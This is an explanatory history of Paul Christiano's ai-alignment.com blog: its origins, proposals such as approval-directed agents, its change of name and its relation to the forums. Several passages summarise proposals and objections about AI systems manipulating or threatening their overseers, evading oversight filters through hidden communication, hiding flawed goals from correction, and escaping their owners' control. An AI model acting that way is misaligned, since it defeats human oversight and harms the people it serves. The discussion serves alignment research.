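# The history and character of Paul Christiano's ai-alignment.com blog

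## What was the blog, and how did it begin?

ai-alignment.com is a blog by the American researcher Paul Christiano about how to make powerful AI systems do what people want. It began around the end of 2014 under the title "AI Control". Its present title is "AI Alignment", which in Christiano's use means the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The posts are working notes, many of them about a single proposal and the ways it might fail.

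The blog is a "publication" on Medium, a general blogging site. A publication is a named collection of posts that can have its own web address. Readers also discussed the posts on LessWrong, a site where people write about reasoning and the risks of AI, and later on the Alignment Forum, a linked site that takes only alignment research.

Christiano was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when the blog began. He finished his PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from data, in 2017. He then worked on alignment at the AI company OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left in 2021, mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work, he said in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session. That April he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

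### The two earlier blogs

Before Medium, Christiano had kept two other blogs. One, Rational Altruist, was about doing good, under the motto "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder". In a post representative of its style, *Certificates of Impact*, Christiano proposed a kind of market in good deeds, where anyone who does something may declare that they own a certificate for it and then sell that certificate. People who use the system treat the buyer as if the buyer had done the deed. If nobody ever sells, charity works as it does now. Rational Altruist also touched on AI. The *Paul Christiano* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a link from 15 May 2014 to the blog's post "Machine intelligence and capital accumulation".

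The other blog, Ordinary Ideas, held technical and speculative pieces. Its best-known post is "A formalization of indirect normativity", from 21 April 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity", which the EA Forum defines on its *Indirect normativity* page as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The alternative is to write the values down directly, which nobody knows how to do.

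Bostrom discussed Christiano's version in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 21*, by the organiser of an online reading group, summarised it. In rough outline, the proposal starts with high-resolution data about a real person and mathematically defines the simplest system that would match those data. That system is treated as a virtual copy of the person. The copy is then imagined in a virtual environment with vast computing power, where it can make further copies of itself and think for a very long time before reporting what it values. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever the copy would report.

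This computation serves only as a definition. Nobody has to run it, and nobody could, because it would take far too much computing power. The AI has to estimate the answer, much as a mathematician can have a well-founded opinion about a number without calculating it.

Christiano wrote most of the essay as a visitor at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His reason for using a virtual person, who has as much time as they need, was practical. He told LessWrong readers that people under threat of catastrophe should put their effort into avoiding death and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

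In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) wrote that his proposal was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. It was, as far as he knew, the first precise specification of a goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that the goal "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. This is a low bar, because a goal can meet it and still lead to a disaster that nobody has foreseen. Christiano told LessWrong readers that they would not want to run an AI with these values. The proposal's advantage was its precision, which allowed people to raise concrete objections.

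One reader soon objected that the simulated person might reason about the AI waiting for the answer, and the AI's choices could then influence that answer. The AI might steer the person towards values that are easy to satisfy. The reader thought this counted against indirect normativity in general. Another reader replied that the simulated person should take no input from the AI and should deliver the answer blind. But once the people inside the simulation understood enough, they might decide to model the AI anyway, and the scheme had no way to stop them.

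### An experiment with comments

The move to Medium began with *Approval directed agents*, an essay in which Christiano worked out an alternative to goal-directed AI. People who worry about AI often worry about machines that pursue goals, and a natural response is to ask why anyone would give an AI goals. Christiano had usually argued that goal-directed machines are to be expected.

The essay has two characters, a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal of his own beyond that. Christiano acknowledged that such an agent may not act optimally, since the best action may have good consequences that Hugh cannot foresee. In chess, for example, Arthur ought to play moves that are actually good, but Hugh may not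 recognise them.

Christiano announced the essay in a short forum post that linked to it. He said he had written it on Medium "as an experiment" because readers there could comment on individual sentences, and he wanted comments of that kind on the writing and on small points. He thought the "big-picture discussion" should probably stay on the forum. At least one reader did this, leaving critical remarks in the margin on Medium and a more favorable overall assessment on the forum. Another was put off because Medium showed commenters' real names, while people on LessWrong knew each other by pseudonyms.

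In practice the two kinds of comment overlapped. On LessWrong a reader asked whether Arthur would try to manipulate Hugh into giving higher ratings, one of the largest questions the essay raises. Christiano answered with an example from an earlier note he had left on the Medium document. Suppose that action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but that Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If the ratings start at 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, an agent that maximizes the rating it receives does X, because X then gets 0.7 and Y only 0.6. Arthur does Y, because he compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same situation, and Y is higher whether the ratings are 0.5 and 0.6 or 0.7 and 0.8.

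The reader was not satisfied and described an argument that could "mindhack" Hugh into an alien set of values. Christiano conceded that some versions of the problem remained. If Arthur expects someone to take over the ratings later and reward the takeover, that expectation can become self-fulfilling. Another commenter complained that the essay relied on a difference between actions and outcomes that it didn't explain, and Christiano pointed to a follow-up post that addressed part of the objection.

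The essay probably dates from December 2014. It was online by the first week of February 2015, when the reading group's organiser quoted it at length in *Superintelligence 21*, called it Christiano's "newer proposal" and set the next session for Monday 9 February.

It is less clear whether the approval essay is the blog's oldest post. On Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, Christiano listed the early posts in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, with "Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem" first and the approval essay second. The list has no dates, but its order could well be chronological, since a post that looks back on the approval essay after about a year comes near the end. But it would be odd for Christiano to call Medium an experiment if he had already been posting there. The self-improvement post may be slightly older, or he may have written it elsewhere and moved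 it, or he may just have listed it first.

### From Ordinary Ideas to machine learning

In his essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano called the idea "closely related" to indirect normativity, the idea from 2012. He wrote that indirect normativity probably included the most credible proposals for defining a powerful agent's goals. Both ideas rely on a person's considered judgment instead of a written list of values.

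The continuity is clearest in *Abstract approval-direction*, a later post on the blog, where Christiano stated the design as a formula. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), a score for how good its operator would judge that action "upon reflection". He noted that a formal version would need formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". The 2012 post had tried to supply such definitions with a virtual copy and unlimited time to think.

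Christiano still wanted to put off philosophy, as he had in 2012, when his proposal left the hard questions to a simulated person. *Indirect decision theory* asked whether researchers need to settle decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, before they build advanced AI, or whether they can leave it to the AI. Christiano contrasted maximising the expected value of the world that results, written 𝔼U(*w*), with maximising the expected value of the action itself, 𝔼U′(*a*). His best reason for studying decision theory at the time was that a machine might need the first rule to keep its parts working together, in which case the second might not be a satisfactory replacement. He still thought the case was weaker than people often assume, and was "not yet convinced" that an AI could not do the work.

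Christiano now had the person judge the agent's next action instead of outcomes. In the 2012 scheme, the overseer has to evaluate outcomes, which in principle means the entire future of the universe, so the overseer has to be extraordinarily intelligent. In the approval essay, Christiano called this probably "impractical overkill" for the agents that people would build in the near future. Neither those agents nor anyone rating their next action has to think about the entire future.

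This makes the proposal more practical for machine learning. A person can rate some actions today, and a system can train on those ratings to predict the rest, but it can't train on the verdict of a simulation that nobody can run. Christiano gave much the same reason in a later forum discussion of a scheme that resembled his old one, saying that a specification of preferences in symbols "isn't suitable for training". He thought such approaches should be plan B at best, in case nothing with more direct feedback worked.

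The titles of the blog's first 41 posts show how far its subject had moved from that of Ordinary Ideas. Several name a method, such as "Challenges for safe AI from RL" (reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards), "Unsupervised learning and AI control" and "Apprenticeship learning and mimicry". Others, like "Reward engineering", "Efficient feedback" and "Synthesizing training data", could almost be headings in an engineering textbook. The blog did not break completely with Ordinary Ideas, as it still included more abstract pieces such as "Of simulations and inductive definitions".

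### The grant of 2015

In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, the Alignment Forum's version of the index, Christiano described the contents as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from new technology. This version was last edited on 2 February 2016.

The grant came from the institute's first round of funding for AI safety research. Fortune (2015) reported at the start of July that Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, had joined the institute in giving about $7 million to 37 research groups. The institute's page for the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists the total as $6.5 million.

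That page summarizes a project on human oversight of autonomous systems without naming the researcher. The project is Christiano's. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a page for the individual grant, contains an identical summary, names him as primary investigator at Berkeley, and lists a recommended amount of $50,000. The 2023 date is only that of the web page. The award was small for the round, since an even split of $6.5 million would have given each recipient about $176,000.

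In the proposal, Christiano compared two ways of running an autonomous system. Involving a human operator in every decision is safe but slow, and the burden grows as the AI gets more capable. A system that pursues a goal without oversight is efficient, but dangerous if the goal is wrong or incomplete. Christiano proposed something in between, in which the system does what the operator *would have done* if involved. He named two problems to solve. The system might do harm by predicting the operator wrongly. The operator might also need to oversee work too complicated for an unaided person to reason about, in which case even a perfect prediction of the operator's judgment would be of little use.

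This is very close to what Christiano was writing on the blog. Arthur, too, acts on a judgment that Hugh has not made, and one of the early posts is titled "Human in counterfactual loop". Christiano's acknowledgement on the index does not give the grant's title, but he almost certainly meant this one.

### From "AI Control" to "AI Alignment"

Christiano took the blog's first title from the "control problem", Bostrom's term for the problem of keeping an advanced AI in line with its makers' wishes. Some of his colleagues disliked the term, including Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety.

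Christiano explained the change in a forum discussion that appears to date from 2018. About a year earlier, he recalled, Bensinger had started an email thread with a dozen people who often used the word "alignment", and had suggested that they use "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Bensinger later clarified that he meant one part of it, which Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another and may not do what the other wants. Bostrom's first such problem is among humans, for instance between the people who pay for an AI project and the people who build it, and his second is between humans and the AI. Christiano had already been using "control" to mean this second problem. He wrote that he had no strong feelings about the word and went along with the consensus.

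The term "alignment" was already in use by then, and another team in the 2015 grant round had described its subject as the "AI alignment problem". But Christiano had been using "control" and "alignment" for different things. His post *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, dated 19 November 2016, treated the three terms as names for increasingly specific problems. Safety was the broadest term, control meant getting AI systems to attempt the right thing, and value alignment meant understanding how to build systems that match human preferences.

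Christiano must have switched from "AI control" to "AI alignment" between early 2017 and August of that year, which agrees with his memory of the email thread. A March 2017 newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's site links to his post about directions and desiderata for "AI control". In August, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) offered about $120,000 of his own funding for independent "AI alignment research". He probably retitled the blog at about the same time, though neither document gives direct evidence of that.

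Readers disagreed about what the new word covered. Some took "alignment" to mean the whole task of making AI turn out well, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had done in an article on Arbital. In the same forum discussion, Christiano listed several cases and asked Bensinger which were failures of alignment. In one, somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world and the AI gives in, although its operators would on reflection call that a mistake. In another, the AI enters a binding agreement that its operators would come to regret. Another participant had considered every case on the list a failure of alignment, but Christiano counted none of them. He argued that an AI can try to do what its operators want and still choose badly, and that people would face such dilemmas even if they never built an AI. He wanted to keep the word for the narrower problem of getting an AI to try to do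 what its operators want, and wrote a post to clarify his definition.

The older term, "control", remained in the blog's Medium address, which ended in "ai-control", and the index of early posts still has the old title. In the field, "control" now usually refers to ways of restraining a model that may be misaligned, but in Christiano's early posts it generally means "alignment".

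## How often did Christiano post, and what are the posts like?

Christiano posted most often in the blog's first year or so. By 2 February 2016, about fourteen months after the blog probably began, the index he kept on Arbital listed 41 posts, or roughly three a month.

The real pace was probably a little faster, because the index leaves out "Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors", from 3 January 2016, and "Concrete approval-directed agents", although Arbital has a copy of the second. The newest title on the index with a known date is from 5 December 2015, so the list may end with that year.

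Most of the exact dates come from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, which cites six of the posts with the day of publication. The dates show that the index is not strictly chronological, since "Scalable AI control", from December 2015, is 14th and "Mimicry and meeting halfway", from September 2015, is 27th. If the rest of the order is roughly right, though, Christiano was posting almost weekly that autumn, because there are eight places on the list between the September post and "Abstract approval-direction", from 28 November.

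No list like the one on Arbital covers the later years, so any count for them is a minimum. Five posts from 2016 have exact dates: 3 January, 21 February, 1 April and two on 19 November. MIRI's bibliography stops in April, so the gap between April and November may not be real. At least two more posts came out in 2017, and one on the meaning of "alignment" followed on 7 April 2018. Christiano published "Inaccessible information" and "Learning the prior" in 2020, and "My research methodology" in March 2021.

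Christiano was still a doctoral student during his busiest stretch of posting, and joined OpenAI after finishing in 2017. The known post dates were already getting further apart in 2016, before he took that job, though the job could explain a slower pace afterwards. In 2016 he also published a research agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with five co-authors.

### The form of a working note

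Many of the posts follow the same pattern as *Concrete approval-directed agents*. In that post, Christiano starts by assuming that someone has a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning, where a system acts in separate rounds and receives a score for each. He then asks how to use the algorithm to build a system that acts effectively in the world and in line with its user's values.

His proposal has two learners, A and B. A suggests an action, and the system usually takes it. Occasionally B looks at the suggestion first and may challenge it. A human operator then decides whether the action was a good idea and whether B was right to object, and gives each learner a score of plus or minus one. The operator can call in more agents of the same kind to help find faults. A trains only on the reviewed actions, so it learns to act as if every action will be reviewed.

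Christiano was open about what could go wrong. The scheme needs an AI that can explain its actions, and he doubted that a system flying a drone could explain why a particular motor movement was right. The operator and the assistants must together be clever enough to judge the explanation. A must also not find a way to win approval by attacking the review itself, for instance by threatening the operator or breaking into the operator's computer. Christiano thought people could already write the code for this agent, but he warned that "it's not going to be pretty" and that in most domains it would do worse than the best existing systems.

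An earlier version of the scheme included "watchdogs", slightly less intelligent programs that filtered what A and B told the operator. Christiano removed them after deciding that they did not help much, because A and B might communicate with the filter in ways nobody noticed. He remarked that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come". He also put off four matters to later posts, one of them "probably quite soon".

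### The approval essay and its revision

*Approval directed agents* is looser and more exploratory. Its agent, Arthur, only does things that look good both to him and to his overseer, Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Christiano therefore had to explain why Hugh would want Arthur at all.

He answered that Hugh rates almost nothing in practice. Arthur only predicts the ratings, so Hugh can spend the day on the beach. Arthur can also imagine a Hugh who has assistants and powerful computers. The decisions can be very small, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next, and Hugh might judge those instead of the program's final move. A system that makes billions of such choices could end up much smarter than Hugh.

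Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently. If the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates everything superficially, the agent, Arthur, does mediocre work and somebody soon notices. An AI with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

Christiano used an example to show that the ratings need some care. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. One remedy is for the ratings to reflect how bad each outcome is. If Hugh gave, say, 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for staying put, Arthur would stay where he is.

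In the essay, Christiano was least sure how to write any of this as a program. He considered a system that understands ordinary language, one that understands only precise mathematics, and one that learns from labelled examples. He felt "less comfortable" with the last and would not have wanted to use it when the stakes were high. He ended with a list of problems, and thought the most important question for later work was whether anyone could build such an agent without some part of it pursuing goals internally.

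About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote that the advantages and concerns had become "much clearer". He now preferred supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. He also now thought that a person who rates an action needs to know only what the AI knows. If an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the person only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain it given the AI's evidence, without finding out where it actually is.

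People could therefore actually do the rating, with help from AI systems. Christiano thought this took the idea from "very speculative" to "something we could literally build today".

It also brought new problems. Real sessions with AI assistants, which might last a week, replaced the long, imaginary reflection of the first essay. Christiano called it a "big open question" whether these sessions would inform a person well enough to judge the AI's decisions. A system that learns from real ratings also has an incentive to manipulate those ratings, and it might propose actions that distort the judgment of anyone who merely looks at them. Some safety researchers thought this problem ruled out the approach.

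He worried less than before about goals inside the agent. He argued that even if every internal step aimed at a high score for the final action, a harmful action would still score badly. He could think of one possible exception but did not take it very seriously. Someone might threaten a component of the AI, such as the part that manages its memory, into forgetting a crucial fact.

The revision also argues more with MIRI, whose researchers wanted a better theory of rational agents before anyone built a powerful one. Christiano replied that an approval-directed agent need not commit to any such theory, because if the theory recommended something repugnant, the human would disapprove and the agent would not do it. Similarly, an AI ordered to switch itself off would do so if the user rewards shutting down, even if it believes it could do more good by running. Christiano admitted that this sheds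 little light on how a machine should doubt its own reasoning and "just defers the problem to the human overseer".

### A note without a proposal

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* is narrower. A popular idea at the time was to have an AI watch what people do, infer what they want (a step called inverse reinforcement learning) and help them get it. Christiano thought this approach was particularly promising, but he wanted to isolate one difficulty, so he made the problem as easy as he could. He assumed unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

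Christiano thought the problem was still far from solved. People make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't always match their wishes, and the table doesn't mark which actions are mistakes. A more accurate model of a person doesn't help, because even a perfect one only reproduces what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the AI needs a theory of human error, and Christiano doubted that this would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is "really" optimising doesn't help either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

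Christiano acknowledged that simple theories of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but thought they probably would not work for designing a city. He advised people who work on goal inference to pay particular attention to mistakes, but the post offers no solution.

### Objections and changes of mind

Christiano sometimes reported changing his mind within weeks or months. One of the first posts set out "the steering problem", a formal statement of one part of AI safety. In *Recent AI safety work*, a round-up for LessWrong readers, he wrote that he had since become much more optimistic about solving versions of it soon. He took his optimism mostly as a sign that the problem left out the hardest parts of AI safety.

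He could also be stubborn. In "Act-based agents" he grouped approval-directed agents with two similar designs, one that imitates its user and one that learns the user's short-term preferences. He argued that all three tolerate errors well, since even an AI that barely understands people can guess that its user would not approve of being killed. If such an AI started out roughly right, it would ask for guidance and its errors would shrink over time.

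Christiano reported an objection from Yudkowsky in the comments under the post. Yudkowsky's concern was that an AI that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, and get the measure slightly wrong. It could then kill its users because that scored highest. Christiano was "not impressed". He wrote that a human would find this a comically bad prediction, so the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that it was bad, or at least uncertain. But he wondered how far this seemed obvious only because humans are good at predicting other humans.

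Another commenter, Ryan Carey, agreed with Christiano about an AI that picks from the range of ordinary human actions. But an AI that searches for the highest-scoring action could leave that range and find something catastrophic. This is a stronger point than Yudkowsky's, because a powerful search could find the cases where the predictions are wrong even if they are few and strange.

In a reply on the blog to Wei Dai, who argued with him online for years, Christiano wrote that he had "become more pessimistic after thinking it through somewhat more carefully". He added that if his next line of thought didn't look good either, which he thought likely, he would have to "step back and think about the situation more broadly". Dai quoted both remarks in a LessWrong comment on an essay by MIRI's Jessica Taylor. Dai didn't explain exactly what had made Christiano more pessimistic, and was unsure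 how far the rethinking would go.

Dai complained that Christiano's plans required more and more of people. The 2012 scheme let a person think in a fairly benign simulated world, but the newer ones required people to make judgments under time pressure while superintelligent machines sent them messages that might be hostile. Dai doubted that human reasoning would stay reliable under those conditions.

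### Fast, but hard to piece together

Blogging let Christiano publish ideas before they were finished, and other researchers could use them soon afterwards. Taylor and colleagues thanked him for "seeding many of the initial ideas" in their agenda. They said he had strongly influenced two of its eight problems, on how to imitate people reliably and how to help an overseer assess what an AI has done. Their bibliography includes his post on the latter from 1 April 2016, only months before the agenda was published.

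But these people already talked to Christiano, and the posts could be useful to them without having withstood wide criticism. Dai estimated on the EA Forum that Christiano's approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's, and worried that it looked more promising only because it was less mature and fewer people had criticised it. Some researchers, including people at MIRI, had looked into it but had not written down their objections.

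The posts were also hard to follow as a whole. Christiano changed his vocabulary as he went along, and adopted the term "act-based" with the proviso "unless I hear something better". A reader who started with an early post could not easily tell which parts he still believed. For example, he withdrew the "watchdogs" in a later post with a different title.

Other people therefore wrote guides to Christiano's work. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* explains the approach through questions and answers, and compares its oversight to a meticulous boss grilling an employee about a report. In August 2020 Chi Nguyen published a summary of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to train an AI on the answers of a human who has help from copies of the current AI, and then to repeat the process. The summary's estimated reading time on the EA Forum is 39 minutes. Issa Rice compiled separate lists of Christiano's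 discussions with Dai and with Yudkowsky.

MIRI (2018) published a critic's summary of Christiano's approach with Christiano's comments and replies in the text, so readers could see where he thought the critic had misunderstood him. Later that year, a selection of his old posts appeared on the Alignment Forum in a fixed reading order.

### "Prosaic AI alignment"

"Prosaic AI alignment", from 19 November 2016, has aged well and can be read without a guide. In it, Christiano considered the possibility that people would build human-level AI from known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI and put the chance of it at more than 10%. He suggested that a large neural network might reproduce quick human thinking, and that reinforcement learning might train it to human level once it had simple additions such as memory and attention.

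Nobody would know how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning works well when there is a number to maximise, such as a score in a game or a company's profit, but there is no such number for what people want. Christiano imagined automated companies that learn to maximise profit. While they are weak, the law can restrain them, and their shareholders keep the profits. Much stronger ones might manipulate governments or extort their rivals, and even their shareholders might lose control of them. Everyone could agree to use only weaker systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

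Researchers in 2016 did not know the details of future AI systems, but Christiano saw no reason to wait. He argued that this uncertainty could slow them down by only a limited amount, because they could always work on the most likely design. If that design had a one in four chance of being right, then knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible. Christiano answered that such claims are very hard to establish because they rule out every possible solution. He thought that if the claim was true, it was even more important to find out early, since the world would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

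A forum reader, TurnTrout, later questioned the essay's claim about reinforcement learning. TurnTrout argued that rewards change how a system thinks without necessarily making it want the reward, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano accepted that a system trained this way need not be trying to get reward, but he did not think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would produce such a mind.

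In August 2026, Christiano called the essay "a good description of 2026" in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He quoted its passage on neural networks, memory and attention, which he had written before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also described the essay as his "best guess" at the time about what transformative AI would look like. The original was more cautious and argued mainly that prosaic AI was plausible enough to deserve most of the field's attention.

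Christiano criticized the essay only for concentrating on inventing new alignment methods and giving too little weight to the scientific understanding of AI systems. He wrote that this was partly a matter of the essay's scope, but that he had also underrated such understanding in 2016. He now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment research.

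## How did the blog fit with sideways-view.com, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum?

From about the end of 2016, Christiano kept a second blog, The Sideways View (sideways-view.com), alongside ai-alignment.com. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) introduced him as someone who blogs about AI alignment on one site and about "a wide range of other interesting topics" on the other.

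Christiano makes the same distinction on his home page. A version from when he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, links separately to "my writing about alignment" and "my blog". The second link presumably leads to The Sideways View, so he may have thought of the alignment posts more as research notes than as a blog.

### A blog for everything else

The Sideways View probably began in November 2016 or slightly earlier. An early post, "Integrity for consequentialists", is dated 14 November 2016 on the EA Forum, five days before two posts on the alignment blog. Christiano asked in "Integrity for consequentialists" how people who judge actions by their consequences can also be trustworthy. He suggested choosing as if everyone would find out what kind of person makes that choice.

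"Moral public goods" is closer to economics. Christiano argued that rich people who would not give a dollar to the poor on their own may still sensibly support a tax that makes all of them give, because everyone else then gives too. Other posts were about whether creatine supplements improve thinking and how carbon dioxide in stuffy rooms affects it.

On Wiblin and Harris's podcast, Christiano explained another of these subjects, divestment from harmful companies. If consumers buy 1% less of a product, workers supply 1% less labour and investors supply 1% less capital, output falls by roughly 1%. Each group's share of that fall depends on how strongly the others respond to changes in price. Christiano had not done the analysis carefully, but he thought selling shares in animal farming companies could plausibly do more good per dollar than eating fewer animal products.

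The Sideways View seems to have replaced Rational Altruist, Christiano's earlier blog about doing good. In *EA reading list* (2020), Richard Ngo put posts from both blogs in a single list, with "Certificates of impact" near "Integrity for consequentialists" and "On SETI" next to "Eight unusual science fiction plots".

### The case of "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano also wrote about AI on The Sideways View. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), published there on 24 February 2018, he took up an old dispute about whether advanced AI will arrive through a sudden breakthrough or continuous acceleration. He expected a "slow takeoff", which he defined as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, far faster than anything in modern history.

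His main argument was that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact. The world would therefore change dramatically before anyone built human-level AI. He thought the best counterargument was that a modest biological difference gave humans enormously more power than chimpanzees. He found it weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas engineers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can.

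This post probably went on the general blog because it is a forecast and doesn't propose a way to train an AI to do what people want. The alignment blog was for work on the alignment problem itself, and other writing about AI could go elsewhere, but the distinction was not very sharp. Christiano considered the question strategically relevant because people will plan differently for a world that AI has already transformed than for one that still looks like 2018.

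Christiano published one of his most debated essays, on AI takeoff speeds, on The Sideways View rather than ai-alignment.com, but most of the debate took place elsewhere. A link post on the forums included a shorter version of the argument that he had first written on Facebook. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, complained on LessWrong that 14 months had passed without a convincing reply from an established researcher. Yudkowsky went through the essay in a live chat in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano, and the forums published the transcript that November. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, called Christiano the current holder of the "gradualist torch", but added that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

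### From link posts to the Alignment Forum

At first, posts from the alignment blog also reached the forums as links, starting with the approval essay. From about 2015, Christiano could post links on the Agent Foundations Forum, a small site for theoretical research whose archive is now on the Alignment Forum. A link post leaves the essay on its original site, so readers can discuss it in either place.

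According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, the Alignment Forum opened as a test version on 10 July 2018 and officially launched on 29 October. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported the launch the same day. The developers, who also ran LessWrong, wanted a single place where the 50 to 100 people then working in the field could talk to one another. They counted ai-alignment.com among the sites that already hosted alignment research, but thought none of them suited discussion within that group. Only members could post on the new forum, but everything on it also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment.

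The forum opened with three "sequences", or sets of posts in a fixed reading order. Two MIRI researchers wrote one about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, put together another on value learning. Christiano arranged the third, on iterated amplification.

A survey of 34 of the invited members had found more demand for new theoretical research, which scored 4.4 out of 5, than for better explanations of ideas that people had already discussed, which scored 3.7. On the survey's scale, 3.7 meant wanting such a post a little less often than every week or two. The forum then planned to publish about one sequence post a day for six to eight weeks.

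Christiano's sequence, *Iterated Amplification*, has a preface and 20 posts in five parts. He wrote in the preface that it was for people who wanted "something more structured than ai-alignment.com". He ordered the posts by subject: the problem, the basic intuitions, the scheme, what was missing from it, and possible ways to fill the gaps. "Clarifying 'AI alignment'", from 2018, therefore comes before "Prosaic AI alignment", from 2016, and the approval essay, the oldest of the three, comes after both.

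He did not rewrite the old essays to make them consistent. The approval essay has a section on black-box search, where a programmer tries many possible agents and judges them only by their behaviour. Christiano originally thought this method could not produce approval-directed agents. The forum version keeps the section, with a note that he no longer agrees with its conclusions and hopes to publish newer work "by the end of 2016". The note was about two years old when the essay reached the forum.

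The schedule also slipped. Posts were still coming out in February 2019, and a reader pointed out that two of them, "Security amplification" and "Meta-execution", were missing from the sequence's table of contents. Only "Security amplification" is there now.

### The path of one essay

"Clarifying 'AI alignment'" had a fairly typical history. Christiano published it on the blog on 7 April 2018, and his definition came up on LessWrong the same month. The full text appeared on the forums in mid-November as the second post in the sequence proper, and drew 84 comments there.

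The essay illustrates Christiano's narrow sense of "alignment" with an assistant that buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. Christiano counted this assistant as aligned, since it is only mistaken about what the user wants. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

In a long comment, Shah compared Christiano's definition with another way of dividing up the problem, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want from an AI and then work out how to get it. Christiano's definition suggested first building an AI that tries to do what people want, and then making it competent enough to succeed. Shah preferred this approach because it isolates the most urgent part. An AI that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause human extinction. Oliver Habryka, one of the forum's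 developers, thought the comment should perhaps be its own post, and Shah hoped to write a fuller version.

### An old essay in somebody else's argument

The first part of Shah's own sequence was mostly existing blog posts by various people, with a note at the top of each. In *Alignment Newsletter 31*, Shah (2018) was excited about the forum and expected to recommend nearly every post in the opening sequences, because they taught some of the field's key ideas. His sequence ended on 3 February 2019, according to LessWrong's *Value Learning* page.

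One of the posts he chose was "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", from 2015. Shah used it as evidence about "ambitious value learning", the idea that an AI could observe people, infer a complete numerical measure of what they value, and maximise it. He thought the obvious version faced major and perhaps insurmountable obstacles.

Shah's sequence presents the essay mainly as a reason to doubt the whole approach of goal inference. The essay supports him, but Christiano had been hopeful about goal inference and wanted people to work on it.

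The change of setting also confused at least one reader, who could not tell whether "ambitious value learning" in Shah's note meant the same thing as "goal inference" in Christiano's title. The two terms are equivalent if one assumes unlimited computing power and data. The essay still used "AI control" in the blog's old sense, more than a year after Christiano had given up the term.

### Publishing in both places

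Later, Christiano usually posted new essays on the blog and the forum at about the same time. "My research methodology" appeared on both in March 2021, and "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications" in December 2022. The second appeared on the forum on 13 December, according to a copy of his profile on Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano's AI Alignment Research* page. Forum readers no longer had to wait months for an essay, and could argue with Christiano while he was still thinking about the subject.

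Medium's margin comments were useful for fixing a draft, while a forum comment could grow into a long thread, and forum readers could vote on posts and comments. By March 2026, Christiano had written 157 posts and 2,346 comments from his forum account, or about 15 comments for every post. The account was 16 years old by then, so the total includes many discussions unrelated to the blog.

Votes did not reliably reflect which posts mattered. "Integrity for consequentialists" has 186 points and 18 comments on the EA Forum, but a post there linking to "Takeoff speeds" and a related article got 4 points and no comments, though it went up within a week of "Takeoff speeds" itself.

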